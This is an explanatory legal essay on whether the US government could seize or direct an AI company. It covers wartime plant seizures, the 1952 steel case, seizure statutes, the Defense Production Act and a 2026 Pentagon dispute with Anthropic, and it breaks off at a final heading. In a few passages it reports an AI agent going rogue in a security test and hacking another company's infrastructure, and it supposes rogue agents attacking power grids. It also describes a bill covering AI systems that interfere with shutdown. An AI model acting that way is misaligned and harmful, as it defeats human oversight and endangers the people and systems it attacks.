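# Legal limits on US government seizure of AI companies: the steel case, wartime takeovers and takings law

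## What a government seizure is, and how the wartime takeovers worked

The United States government can take over a private company, and it has done so dozens of times. Railroads, coal mines, an aircraft factory and a mail-order retailer were all under federal control for part of the 1940s. Whether the government could do the same to a company that builds artificial intelligence, and who would have to agree, depends on rules that Congress and the courts worked out for businesses like these. In outline, the government does not need the company's consent, but it usually needs a statute from Congress, and it has to pay for what it takes.

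In a seizure, the government takes possession or control of a private business, often for a limited time and without becoming its owner. In August 1942, the US government held the General Cable plant in Bayonne, New Jersey, for a week and then returned it. Nationalization goes further, because the government becomes the lasting owner or controller of a business or a whole industry, as Britain's did with the country's coal mines in 1947. Eminent domain is the government's power to take private property for public use if it pays. The US government used this power during the Second World War to take part of the York Safe & Lock Company in Pennsylvania, which it transferred to another manufacturer. Regulation leaves the owner in charge but restricts what the owner may do. For example, the retailer Montgomery Ward was subject to wartime price ceilings on clothing but still ran its own stores.

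Federal control of an AI company's data centers for a few months would be a seizure. Permanent federal ownership of the company, including its model weights (the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model), would be nationalization. A forced sale of one data center would be eminent domain, and a compulsory safety test before release would be regulation. These categories overlap. Justice William Douglas wrote in 1952 that even a week-long seizure is a complete condemnation that the government must pay for, and that a permanent one would amount to nationalization.

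Government seizures raise two constitutional questions. The first is whether the president needs authority from an act of Congress to order a seizure or can rely on inherent power, meaning power claimed directly from the Constitution. The second is what the government must pay. The Fifth Amendment forbids it to take private property for public use without "just compensation", which normally means market value. Lawyers call any government act that triggers this duty a taking.

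### How a seized firm was run

Most wartime seizures began with a labor dispute. From January 1942, these disputes went to the National War Labor Board, which President Franklin Roosevelt had set up to settle them. If the employer or the union defied the Board, or a strike went ahead anyway, the president could name the plant in an executive order and direct a cabinet officer to take possession of it. The Secretary of the Interior took over the coal mines, and his department printed posters announcing the seizure.

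After that, little changed in daily operations. In one of his orders, Roosevelt told the Secretary of War to let the managers carry on "to the maximum degree possible". The fullest description of the arrangement is in President Harry Truman's 1952 order seizing the steel mills, which Justice Hugo Black attached to the Supreme Court opinion striking it down, *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). Under that order, the managers went on collecting and paying out money in the company's name, and the company could still pay dividends and bond interest. The Secretary of Commerce asked the company presidents to serve as operating managers for the United States, but he could override any of this. He was to return the mills once he judged that the government no longer needed to hold them and that they would keep running.

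A seizure put the government in the employer's place in labor negotiations, so it could put into effect the terms that the owner had refused. These were typically a wage increase or "maintenance of membership", a clause requiring union members to stay in the union while the contract lasted. The government then returned the plant, and in most cases the managers kept the new terms. In about ten of these labor seizures, nobody had stopped work. The S. A. Woods Machine Company of South Boston had no strike, but the government held it for three years and imposed a maintenance-of-membership clause that the War Labor Board had recommended.

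### The Smith–Connally Act

Roosevelt had no statute written for strikes during the first eighteen months of the war. On June 25, 1943, he vetoed the War Labor Disputes Act, and Congress overrode him the same day. A contemporary news report in the New Zealand archive Papers Past gives the votes as 244 to 108 in the House and 56 to 25 in the Senate. The Act is usually called the Smith–Connally Act, after Representative Howard Smith of Virginia and Senator Tom Connally of Texas. Roosevelt accepted the bill's purpose but thought that it would cause strikes in war plants.

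The seizure power that the U.S. Congress (1943) enacted was an amendment to section 9 of the Selective Training and Service Act of 1940, the draft law. Section 9 already let the president take a plant whose owner refused to fill government orders or to put them first. The amendment extended this to labor trouble, and its reach was very wide: any plant, mine or facility equipped to produce articles or materials that "may be required for the war effort" or might be useful to it. The trigger was narrower. The president had to investigate, then find and proclaim that

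- a strike or other labor disturbance had interrupted operations,
- the interruption would unduly impede or delay the war effort, and
- seizure was necessary to keep the plant running.

The government had to return the property as soon as practicable, and no later than sixty days after output had recovered to its earlier level. Because the sixty days ran from the recovery, not the takeover, a plant could stay in federal hands for a long time if unresolved trouble kept output down. During federal control, existing wages and conditions stayed in force unless the War Labor Board and the president both approved a change.

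Once the government had taken possession of a plant, anyone who encouraged, directed or funded a strike, lockout or slowdown there faced a fine of up to $5,000, a year in prison, or both. Paying strike benefits counted as funding. But the Act did not penalize individuals for merely stopping work or refusing to continue. This exception matters more for an AI company than it did for a coal company, because so much of an AI company's value lies in its employees' knowledge and skills, and a statute on this model would not stop researchers from resigning.

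At plants still in private hands, the Act required unions to give notice of a dispute that threatened war production, keep working for thirty days, and then let the government hold a secret ballot on whether to strike. In a June 1946 message on later labor legislation (Truman Library, 1946), Truman said that events had proved Roosevelt right in warning that the strike votes would promote conflict.

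The power to seize plants under the Act ended on December 31, 1946, when Truman proclaimed the end of hostilities. The power to keep operating plants already seized ended six months later. *The Smith–Connally Act and Labor Battles on the Home Front*, an article by the historian Stephanie Hinnershitz for the National WWII Museum, puts the expiry in the fall of 1945. That is too early, because Truman used the Act to seize coal mines in May 1946.

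### Four takeovers and their legal basis

The best source for checking which law each seizure relied on is a table that Justice Felix Frankfurter appended to his own opinion in the steel case, available on Justia. It lists the industrial seizures that presidents had carried out since the Civil War, with the dates, the statute cited in each order and the outcome. Every Second World War order used the stock phrase "the Constitution and laws", so Frankfurter recorded a statute only where the president had named one.

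| Business | In government hands | Statute named in the order | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| North American Aviation | June 9 – July 2, 1941 | None | Wage increase, maintenance of membership |
| Coal mines | May 2 – October 12, 1943 | None | Six-day week, to raise take-home pay |
| Railroads | Late December 1943 – January 18, 1944 | Army Appropriations Act of 1916 | Both sides accepted a wage compromise |
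| Montgomery Ward, Chicago | April 25 – May 9, 1944 | None | Expired union contract extended until a union election |
| Montgomery Ward, Detroit and elsewhere | December 27, 1944 – October 18, 1945 | Smith–Connally Act and the 1940 draft law | Union terms in force during the seizure |
| Soft-coal mines | May 21, 1946 – June 30, 1947 | The 1940 draft law as amended by Smith–Connally | Government signed a contract with the union |

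Workers struck at North American Aviation's military aircraft plant in Inglewood, California, on June 5, 1941, six months before Pearl Harbor. Roosevelt seized the plant four days later, and the strike ended the next day. Seizure statutes existed by then, but none dealt with strikes. Roosevelt relied instead on the company's contracts with the government and on the government's ownership of machinery, materials and unfinished work inside the plant. That is a much narrower claim than a general power to seize businesses. Truman's lawyers nevertheless made the seizure their chief precedent in 1952, and Justice Robert Jackson, in the concurrence reproduced by the LSU Law Center, refused to treat it as a precedent.

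The coal seizure of May 1943 was much larger. Nearly 500,000 miners had gone on strike under John L. Lewis of the United Mine Workers, according to the National WWII Museum, and Roosevelt took the mines without naming any statute. The miners walked out again on June 1 and June 20, while the government held the mines, and five days later Congress passed Smith–Connally. The government took coal mines again in November 1943 and in 1944, 1945 and 1946. During the 1946 seizure, the Secretary of the Interior negotiated with the union himself and agreed to a wage increase, a welfare and retirement fund and new safety rules. The government held those mines for just over thirteen months, until six months after the Act's seizure power expired, which was the longest the Act allowed.

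Roosevelt seized the railroads in December 1943 under the Army Appropriations Act of August 29, 1916, rather than Smith–Connally, which was then six months old. The 1916 act lets the president, acting through the Secretary of War, take over any transportation system "in time of war". Smith–Connally covered places equipped for manufacture, production or mining, and a railroad is not obviously any of these. Some later railroad orders cited both statutes, which probably contributes to confusion about the legal basis for the 1943 seizure. Roosevelt acted before a stoppage could begin and returned the lines in about three weeks.

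The Montgomery Ward seizure is the one people remember, because soldiers carried the company's 70-year-old chief executive, Sewell Avery, out of his Chicago office in front of photographers. Avery had refused to sign a union contract that the War Labor Board had ordered. *April 8, 1952*, a short history of the steel seizure in the ABA Journal, reports that the union's 12,000 members were on strike at the time, though Frankfurter's table records no stoppage. Avery made the serious legal objection that his company sold consumer goods and was not engaged in war production. It also supplied farmers and the armed forces. A poll found that 60 percent of Americans opposed the seizure, a House committee investigated, and the government left after two weeks.

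The legal basis for that first Montgomery Ward seizure was unclear. Roosevelt's order named no statute, but Attorney General Francis Biddle, in his formal opinion to the president, based the seizure on the Smith–Connally Act. Biddle then argued to the House committee that the president also had inherent power to seize the company, a claim Frankfurter attributed to "the ardor of advocates in claiming everything". Roosevelt cited the Act when he seized the company's properties again in December, and a federal appeals court upheld that seizure in 1945 on the statute alone, so the courts never decided whether he could have acted without a statute.

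### How many seizures, and how long they lasted

Frankfurter's table lists 84 seizures from the Civil War to 1950, one per row. Of these, 67 fall in the years 1941 to 1946, and 59 of those 67 arose from labor disputes. The number of companies seized was far larger, since a single row can cover the nation's railroads or half of its oil-refining capacity.

After Congress passed the Smith–Connally Act, presidents almost always named a statute when they ordered a seizure. Roosevelt had named one in only one of his twelve seizures before the Act, although Frankfurter thought that existing law covered three. From the Act's passage to the end of 1946, Roosevelt and Truman named one in 53 of 55. The ABA Journal's description of takeovers of this era as "sometimes specifically authorized by Congress" is therefore too weak for the later part of the war. Naming a statute does not prove that it applied,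 and courts had little chance to decide whether it did. The table on Justia marks only six of the 59 labor seizures as having drawn a challenge to their validity.

About half of the 67 labor seizures ended within three months, and eight lasted more than a year. Thirteen ended in the last week of August 1945, just after Japan stopped fighting, which suggests that the government held some of those firms until the war was over rather than until the dispute was settled.

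Only eight seizures had nothing to do with strikes, but they may be the better guide for an AI company, whose dispute with Washington would more likely concern its management or its refusal of a government order than a walkout. These seizures lasted longer than the strike seizures, half of them for over a year, and the government interfered more. Brewster Aeronautical was late delivering Navy and Army aircraft, and the government held it for a month in 1942 while a new board and new officers took over. The government did much the same at Triumph Explosives after a scandal over payments to procurement officers. The Lord Manufacturing Company of Erie, Pennsylvania, would not deliver goods at the prices the Secretary of the Navy had fixed, so the Navy's appointees ran it until August 1945. Roosevelt could cite a provision for that seizure that Congress had passed in February 1944 specifically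 to cover contractors that refused the government's price.

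## Whether a president can seize a company without Congress: the steel case of 1952

When the Smith–Connally power ran out at the end of 1946, Congress chose not to renew it. In April 1952, Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, without citing a statute. The steel companies sued, and the Supreme Court ruled against him six to three in *Youngstown*, its first review of such a seizure. A president therefore cannot normally take over a company without authority from Congress. The case did not settle whether an extreme emergency would change that. Four of the nine justices thought it could, and three others left at least part of the question open.

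### The strike threat, the order and the injunction

The steelworkers' contracts were due to expire on December 31, 1951, during the Korean War. The federal government was controlling wages and prices and needed enormous amounts of steel for weapons. On December 22, Truman referred the dispute to the Wage Stabilization Board, a federal body that could only recommend terms, and the union put off its strike. The union accepted the recommendations the Board made in March, but the companies rejected them. Truman told Congress that, apart from seizure, the only way to avoid a shutdown was to give the companies a large price increase, which he believed would wreck price controls. The union called a strike for one minute past midnight on April 9, and Truman issued his seizure order a few hours before.

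Truman could have used the Taft–Hartley Act of 1947 instead of seizing the mills. Under the act, a president facing a strike that would "imperil the national health or safety" could appoint a board of inquiry and then ask a court to forbid the strike for up to 80 days. If that failed, he had to report to Congress and recommend what to do next. Truman's lawyers argued that the Wage Stabilization Board had already delayed the strike by 99 days, longer than Taft–Hartley could have delayed it. Truman reported the seizure to Congress the morning after he ordered it, and on April 21 he wrote again to say that Congress could reject it, but Congress took no action.

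The companies sued in federal district court in Washington, where the government claimed that the president had the power to meet any emergency and that no court could review his finding that one existed. Judge David Pine (1952), in an opinion also titled *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, rejected both claims on April 29. He could not see how several earlier seizures that nobody had challenged in court could make a later one legal. He also wrote that a strike, "with all its awful results", would do the public less harm than a court's acceptance of unlimited executive power.

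Pine's injunction took effect on April 30, and the court of appeals suspended it the same day. The Supreme Court took the case on May 3, heard it on May 12 and 13, and ruled on June 2. The government gave up the mills, and about 560,000 steelworkers went on strike for 53 days. They settled in late July on essentially the terms the union had proposed four months earlier.

### Black's argument

Black, writing for the Court, reasoned that a president's power to seize property has to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. He found no act that authorized this seizure. Two statutes let the president take property under certain conditions, but the government admitted that it had not met them. Its lawyers called the procedure in one of the statutes, the Defense Production Act, "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming". Congress had also rejected an amendment to the Taft–Hartley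 bill that would have allowed emergency seizures.

That left the Constitution, and Truman's lawyers relied on three clauses, which give the president the "executive Power", make him commander in chief, and require him to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed". Black accepted that commanders have broad powers where fighting is going on, but he did not think the commander in chief could take private property to keep a labor dispute from stopping production, even if the "theater of war" was an expanding concept. The other two clauses are about carrying out laws, and Black thought Truman was making one. Like a statute, Truman's order gave reasons for a policy, laid down rules and authorized an official to issue more of them. Congress could have done all of this, and Black held that it had not lost that power when earlier presidents seized businesses without its approval.

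Black's argument depends on what kind of act a seizure is, so a worse crisis would not have helped Truman. The four justices who joined Black's opinion also wrote separately, and Frankfurter added a note saying that the separation of powers seemed to him more complicated and flexible than Black had made it appear. Lawyers now rely on Jackson's concurrence more than on Black's opinion.

### Jackson's three categories

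Jackson, in his concurrence in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer*, thought that a president's power rises and falls with what Congress has done. He described three situations, calling the grouping "somewhat over-simplified":

1. The president acts with the express or implied authorization of Congress. His power is at its greatest, and anyone challenging a seizure would have a heavy burden of persuasion.
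2. Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. The president has only his own powers, but there is a "zone of twilight" in which he and Congress may share authority, and events are likely to matter more than legal theory.
3. The president acts against the express or implied will of Congress. His power is "at its lowest ebb", and he can win only if the Constitution puts the matter beyond Congress's control.

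Jackson put the steel seizure in the third category. It did not fall in the first because the government had conceded that Congress had not authorized it. It did not fall in the twilight zone because Congress had already legislated on the subject, providing three procedures that Truman had not used. If the government needed supplies for itself, it could seize a plant that failed to fill its compulsory orders, or it could condemn the property. If the danger was to the general economy, it could use a separate statutory procedure.

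The other justices in the majority put more weight on the 1947 refusal. The Senate Labor Committee had considered a general seizure power and decided that Congress should instead pass a special law for each emergency. The House rejected, by more than three to one, an amendment to let the president seize industries threatened with a shutdown. Frankfurter considered this equivalent to a written prohibition. He also counted at least sixteen statutes since 1916 that had authorized seizures, all with limits, and concluded that Congress regarded seizure as too drastic to leave unrestricted. Justice Harold Burton, in his concurrence in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer*, likewise thought Congress had reserved the decision to seize for itself.

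Douglas argued that only Congress could authorize a seizure because only Congress could pay for one. Justice Tom Clark did not join Black's opinion. He voted against Truman because he believed that when Congress has laid down a procedure for a particular kind of crisis, the president has to follow it. He relied on *Little v. Barreme*, an early case in which Congress had authorized the seizure of ships sailing to French ports and the Court held that the president could not order the seizure of a ship sailing from one.

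The majority's reasoning is weakest where it treats Congress's decision not to grant the seizure power as a ban on using it. As the dissenters pointed out, no words in Taft–Hartley prohibited seizure. This objection is weaker against Jackson's concurrence, because he relied on statutes that Congress had passed.

### The dissent

Chief Justice Fred Vinson, joined by Justices Stanley Reed and Sherman Minton, thought that Truman had been carrying out the law. Congress had appropriated $130 billion for defense and military aid since the Korean War began, and had set up the price controls. A steel shutdown would have undermined the defense program, and a large price increase would have undermined the controls. Vinson compared the seizure to a court order that keeps things as they are until a case can be heard. Truman had acted temporarily, told Congress at once and promised to accept its decision.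 Vinson complained that, under the majority's view, a president facing disaster could do no more than send Congress a message.

Vinson also relied on history, including Lincoln's seizure of railroads and telegraph lines and Roosevelt's wartime takeovers. His best precedent was *United States v. Midwest Oil Co.* (1915), in which the Court upheld President William Howard Taft's withdrawal of public oil lands from sale even though a statute had opened them to buyers. Frankfurter persuasively answered that presidents had withdrawn public land 252 times over 80 years and Congress had gone along with it, while the steel seizure had only three comparable precedents, all between June and December 1941. Vinson's account of the emergency is harder to dismiss, because the companies had not contested the government's sworn evidence about how much steel the military needed.

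### Could a worse emergency justify a seizure?

The 6–3 result makes the Court look more united on presidential power than it was. The justices divided quite differently on whether a president could ever seize a business without a statute:

| Justice | Steel seizure | Seizure without a statute in a graver emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Unlawful | No |
| Douglas | Unlawful | No, unless Congress ratifies it afterward |
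| Jackson | Unlawful | No general emergency power, but limits of military command left open |
| Frankfurter | Unlawful | Left open |
| Burton | Unlawful | Left open for invasion, attack or total war |
| Clark | Unlawful | Yes, if Congress has not prescribed a procedure |
| Vinson, Reed, Minton | Lawful | Yes, at least until Congress can act |

Four justices accepted some inherent power to seize. Clark wrote that where Congress had not acted, the president's power depended on "the gravity of the situation confronting the nation".

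Frankfurter did not decide whether a president could seize property in a field where Congress had passed no relevant legislation, or for a short, stated period that would end automatically unless Congress approved the seizure. Truman's order had no end date. Burton left open what a president could do in "an imminent invasion or threatened attack", or through a military command to a nation mobilized for total war.

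Jackson conceded much less. He would have given the president the widest latitude in commanding the armed forces against the outside world, and he declined to define the full scope of that power. But he denied that it covered taking property merely because the military needed it. He also rejected a general emergency power, partly because Congress could grant such powers quickly and often had. In 1939, the attorney general had listed 99 statutes giving the president special powers in war or emergency. Jackson cited Weimar Germany as a warning. Its constitution let the president suspend individual rights in an emergency, and German governments used that power more than 250 times in 13 years. Hitler then persuaded President Hindenburg to suspend the rights again, and they were never restored.

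So the case did not abolish inherent emergency power, although no majority endorsed it either.

### How later courts used the categories

The Supreme Court adopted Jackson's framework in *Dames & Moore v. Regan*, a case that arose from the Iran hostage crisis. After militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, President Jimmy Carter declared a national emergency and froze the Iranian government's assets in the United States under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (Gillman, Graber and Whittington 2013). To carry out the deal that freed the hostages, the government canceled court orders that American creditors had obtained against the frozen assets, sent the assets to Iran and suspended claims that could go to an international tribunal.

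In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), Justice William Rehnquist upheld all of these measures. The emergency statute covered the canceled orders and the transfers. No statute authorized the president to suspend the claims, but Congress had long accepted that presidents settle Americans' claims against foreign governments and had passed related laws. Rehnquist treated this as implied approval. He also saw Jackson's categories more as points on a spectrum than as separate boxes.

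Statutes that did not quite cover the president's action helped Carter and Reagan but hurt Truman, because Congress had accepted claims settlements for generations but had debated plant seizures and refused to authorize them. Presidents have no comparable record of taking over domestic companies in peacetime with Congress's acquiescence, so *Dames & Moore* would probably not help a president who took over an AI company in peacetime.

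*Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015) is a rare example of a president winning in Jackson's third category. Congress had passed a law letting Americans born in Jerusalem list "Israel" as their birthplace on their passports, and the State Department refused to comply. The Court sided with the president because the Constitution gives him alone the power to recognize foreign governments. He has no such exclusive power to take over a business, since Black wrote in the steel case that Congress's power to authorize the taking of private property was beyond question.

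### Two orders against an AI company

Suppose a president orders the Secretary of Defense to take over an AI lab because the military wants its most capable model, and cites only the Constitution. A court would very likely rule against the order. The president's claim to authority would be close to Truman's in the steel case, and weaker in one respect, because Truman faced a shutdown and the lab is still operating. Jackson put the steel seizure in his third category largely because Congress had provided other ways for the government to get what it needed. The government could fairly reply that the 1947 refusal concerned industrial stoppages, and that Congress has never voted on seizing a lab for its capabilities. But as long as statutes like those Jackson relied on remain in force, a president who bypasses them is in much the same position as Truman.

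An attack in progress is a harder case. Suppose AI agents running in a commercial data center are breaking into the control systems of power companies, and the president orders federal officials to take control of the servers. Clark and the three dissenters could have accepted this if Congress had prescribed no other procedure, and Burton expressly left open what a president could do about a threatened attack. If the order expired after a few days unless Congress approved it, it would also be the kind of temporary seizure that Frankfurter did not rule on. Older case law also supports the seizure. In *United States v. Russell* (1872), which Vinson quoted, the Court said that officers may take private property in extreme necessity during war or "immediate and impending public danger", provided the emergency is real and the government pays.

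The president's case for a seizure would depend heavily on where the attack came from. Jackson allowed the president latitude when using force against the outside world, but an AI-driven attack may start inside an American company. Rozen (2026), in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, reported that an OpenAI agent had gone rogue during a security test and set off a hack that compromised the infrastructure of another AI company, Hugging Face. Such an incident looks more like an industrial accident than an invasion. The president's case would be stronger if a foreign government were directing the agents.

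The company could also dispute whether there was an emergency. Truman's lawyers said courts could not review this, but Pine disagreed, and even the dissenters were willing to assume that courts could. The justification would end when the attack ended. If officials then kept the servers to study the company's model, the president would be back to seizing a lab for its capabilities.

### What an unpassed bill says about Congress's will

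In July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that incident, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill that bears on this second scenario. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to restrict or shut down an AI system after a "covered incident". Such incidents include

- interference with a lawful shutdown instruction,
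- unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage, and
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The initial definitions cover systems trained with more than $100 million worth of computing power, at companies earning at least $500 million a year from them. A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and go to a federal appeals court within 60 days, but asking for reconsideration would not suspend the order. Disobeying could cost up to $20 million a day. The company would also have to preserve the model weights. The bill does not let the government take possession of the weights, the servers or the company.

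Congress had not passed the bill by August 6, when *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) reported Lieu's call for action before the end of the year. While it remains a proposal, the bill is poor evidence of what Congress wants. In 1947, by contrast, Congress debated seizure, voted it down and enacted a different procedure instead. A bill that has not passed may have stalled for lack of time or interest, which is closer to the silence of Jackson's twilight zone than to a refusal.

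A president could not treat the bill as permission either. As Frankfurter wrote of the steel crisis, "The need for new legislation does not enact it." The bill would also give a company only a weak argument that the president does not already have the power to order a shutdown, because sponsors of the wartime seizure legislation had said that they were only backing up a power the president already had.

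Passing the bill could weaken a president's claim to seize servers on his own authority. Congress would have prescribed a procedure for rogue AI systems that leaves the company in possession and lets it go to court. Under Clark's reasoning, the president would have to use that procedure. If Congress also voted down an amendment allowing federal officials to take physical control, the situation would closely resemble that of 1947.

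### The remedy, and why it would work less well for model weights

A company that wins a case like this gets an injunction, a court order requiring officials to stop. The steel companies sued Secretary of Commerce Charles Sawyer instead of Truman because the Supreme Court had refused in an earlier case to issue orders controlling a president. But courts can restrain an officer who acts without legal authority.

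The government argued that an injunction was unnecessary because the companies could sue for money later. Courts normally don't issue an injunction if money would make up for the harm. But Black doubted that the companies could recover anything for an unlawful seizure, because earlier cases suggested that the government did not have to pay for property its officers took without authority. He also thought the damage from government control of an operating business would be difficult or impossible to measure. Both points would help an AI company that asked a court to block a seizure.

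Timing would be a bigger problem. The courts handled the steel case very quickly, but the government still held the mills for almost eight weeks because the court of appeals had suspended Pine's injunction. That did limited harm to the companies' ownership of their plants, because the government no longer had the mills once it returned them.

Unlike steel mills, model weights can be copied, so the government could return a company's servers and keep the model. A judge could order officials to delete every copy, but the company would have trouble checking that they had, and government engineers would still remember what they had learned from the model. No court has ruled on this, so it is an inference from the steel case and the fact that weights can be copied. If this is right, an AI company would need an order against copying within hours of a seizure, and if that order were suspended, as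 the court's order was in 1952, the company could lose most of what it was suing to protect.

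## Which statutes would let the government take over or direct an AI company

After the steel case, a president who wants control of an AI company needs a statute. Some statutes let the government take possession of a business, while others leave the owner in possession but let the government direct what the business produces and who gets it. No statute now in force clearly allows the government to take possession of an AI company in peacetime, though one comes fairly close. The main power to direct a company is in the Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA). It is broad, but it expires on December 11, 2026, unless Congress renews it.

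### Powers to take possession

Black named two statutes in the steel case. One was Title II of the DPA, which let the government requisition property. Congress allowed it to expire in 1953, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. The other, section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948, is still law (*Utilization of industry*, 50 U.S.C. 3816).

Two other statutes let the government take possession. The *Industrial mobilization* provision, 10 U.S.C. 4882 (cited as section 2538 in older articles), applies to manufacturing plants in wartime. Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934, 47 U.S.C. 606, applies to radio and wire communications.

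| Power | Trigger | What the government can take | Fit with a model served over the internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective Service Act, section 18 | A company refuses or fails to fill a military order; no war needed | Any plant, mine or other facility of that company | Doubtful: covers "articles or materials", not services |
| Title 10, section 4882 | War or imminent war, and a refused order | A plant that makes, or could readily make, arms or "necessary supplies" | Poor: the wording is about manufacturing |
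| Communications Act, section 706(c) | Proclaimed war, threat of war, disaster or other national emergency | Radio stations and certain navigational transmitters | Almost none |
| Communications Act, section 706(d) | Proclaimed state or threat of war | Facilities for wire communication | Arguable for network lines, weak for the model |

Section 18 is the most useful of these to the government because it works in peacetime. If the president decides that national security requires prompt delivery of something Congress has authorized the government to buy exclusively for the armed forces, he can order it from a company able to produce it. If the company refuses to give the order the required priority, misses the deadline or supplies the wrong "kind or quality", he can take immediate possession of its facilities and have a government agency run them. The government must pay the company a fair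 rental. Smith–Connally required the government to return a plant within sixty days after its production recovered, but section 18 sets no deadline for returning facilities.

Before placing an order above $25 million, the president must notify the Armed Services Committees and wait for 60 days of continuous session. The statute lets either house veto the order during that time. The Supreme Court held one-house vetoes unconstitutional in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), so the veto is probably void, but the notice and waiting requirements may survive. Recesses of more than three days do not count toward the 60 days, so the wait could last for months.

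The harder problem is that section 18 covers "articles or materials", and a company that answers customers' requests over the internet is selling a service. Congress added "services" to the DPA's allocation power in 1991, but never to section 18. The government could try to get around this by ordering a copy of the model weights on a drive and calling that an article. The company would answer that it does not sell copies of its weights, but section 18 also covers a facility that the president finds can be "readily converted" to producing what he wants, and copying a file requires no conversion. A court would still have to accept that a file is an article under a 1948 statute written for factories.

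Even if the government won that argument, it might not get the computers the AI company uses. Section 18 covers the facilities "of such person", meaning the company that refused the order, and many AI developers rent their computing capacity from cloud companies. To take that capacity, the government might first have to place a separate order with the cloud company and have that order refused too.

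Section 4882 of Title 10 has the same basic design, but it applies only to manufacturing plants, and only in war or when war is imminent. It would fit a chip factory much better than an AI developer.

Section 706 of the Communications Act lets the president act even if no company has refused an order. In wartime or under a threat of war, the president can close facilities for wire communication or authorize a federal department to use or control them. Congress added this power in January 1942. A committee report in the Congressional Serial Set explained that the equivalent power from the First World War had lapsed. The government could argue that a data center is a facility for wire communication because it sends and receives data over cables, but the same reading would cover almost any office with an internet connection. An order to close the lines running into the data center fits the wording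 far better, but it would take the model offline without giving the government the weights.

The president could not easily use that power against the rogue AI agents in the earlier example. He would have to proclaim a threat of war, which would be hard to justify without a foreign government behind the agents.

The two statutes on seizing plants apply only after the government has placed an order and the company has refused or failed to fill it. A president who sent officials to take over an AI lab without first placing an order would be in the same position as Truman, who seized the steel mills without statutory authority.

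### Priority orders, compelled contracts and allocation

The DPA's powers to direct production are in Title I, and the central text is the U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders* (50 U.S.C. 4511). It authorizes the president to do three things for the national defense:

- issue a priority order, which a company must fill before its other orders,
- require a company he finds capable of the work to accept such an order, and
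- allocate "materials, services, and facilities", which means deciding how they are distributed.

Under the Defense Production Act, a priority order would put the Pentagon's requests ahead of other customers' if an AI company's servers were full. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, describes priority orders as the act's workhorse, which the government regularly uses for defense purchases, including software. Compelled acceptance would let the government impose such an order on a company that did not want to work for the Pentagon.

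Allocation could go much further. During the Korean War, the government used this power to ration aluminum and copper between military and civilian production. An equivalent order today might reserve half of a data center's chips for military work. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's highest appeals court, found that the government has barely used the power since then, so courts have had few chances to define it.

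Title I excludes contracts of employment, so the government cannot use it to make researchers work. Before controlling a material in the civilian market, the president must also find that it is scarce and essential to defense, and that meeting the military's needs without such control would seriously disrupt civilian supply. Chips might meet that test, but a model is harder to call scarce because the company can copy it.

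Title I also doesn't mention taking possession. In theory the government could allocate all of a company's computing capacity to itself, leaving the owner with very little. A court would probably be suspicious of such an order, because the president would be using allocation to get the same result as requisitioning property, a power that Congress put in a separate title and let lapse.

The government has already applied a milder part of the DPA to AI. In an executive order, President Joe Biden used Title VII, which covers information gathering, to make AI companies report on their training runs, safety tests and model weights. President Donald Trump later rescinded the order.

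### The threat to Anthropic

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, and gave him until that Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms. Anthropic's contract barred the military from using its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The Pentagon had agreed to those limits, but in January Hegseth ordered that all its AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Hegseth said he would invoke the Defense Production Act (DPA) if Anthropic refused. AP reported that some experts considered this use of the act unprecedented.

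Rozenshtein's analysis depends on what the government would have ordered. It could have demanded the same model without the contractual limits, or required Anthropic to retrain the model to remove its built-in restrictions.

The first demand could be decided either way. The government would argue that it is asking for an existing product on different terms, because the weights and capabilities are unchanged. It could also rely on the allocation power, which lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary. Anthropic would argue that the government is demanding a new product, because the limits are part of the service and Anthropic doesn't sell an unrestricted Claude to anyone.

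The regulations help Anthropic somewhat, because they let a company reject a priority order for an item it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale. But both rules apply unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise, so the executive branch could remove them by itself. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation language arguably favors the government, and that seems right as long as the government asks only for access to the existing model.

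Retraining Claude is a much bigger demand. Federal agencies, including the Federal Emergency Management Agency, have interpreted the DPA as allowing the government to force a company to make something it does not normally make. Baker disagrees, arguing that Congress would have had to state such a power clearly. The government's best textual argument is that the DPA defines "services" to include developing a critical technology item, and the government could describe retraining Claude as such development.

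The nearest comparison is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, an old statute that only fills gaps in courts' procedures. A magistrate judge in New York refused, concluding that the government wanted authority "that Congress chose not to confer". The DPA does let the government compel production, so the Pentagon would start from a stronger position than the FBI did, but it would still be asking a company to build something the company had chosen not to build.

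Forced retraining also raises an unresolved First Amendment question. If choosing how a model responds is like editing a newspaper, an order to remove Claude's objections to mass surveillance would make Anthropic express views it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognized that some algorithmic selection of content is protected expression, but several justices questioned how far that protection extends. The government could answer that it is buying a tool for internal military use and that nobody would take the tool's output for Anthropic's opinion. The speech argument is weaker against an order that only lifts contractual limits, because Anthropic would not have to change what the model says.

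Because refusing such an order can be a crime, a company would probably comply under protest and ask a court to block it within days. If the order required retraining a model, a court ruling would help little unless it came before the retraining was done. The government can also change a company's behavior by threatening an order without issuing one. Rozenshtein points out that Hegseth only had to make the threat credible enough to change Anthropic's behavior.

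### What the Pentagon did instead

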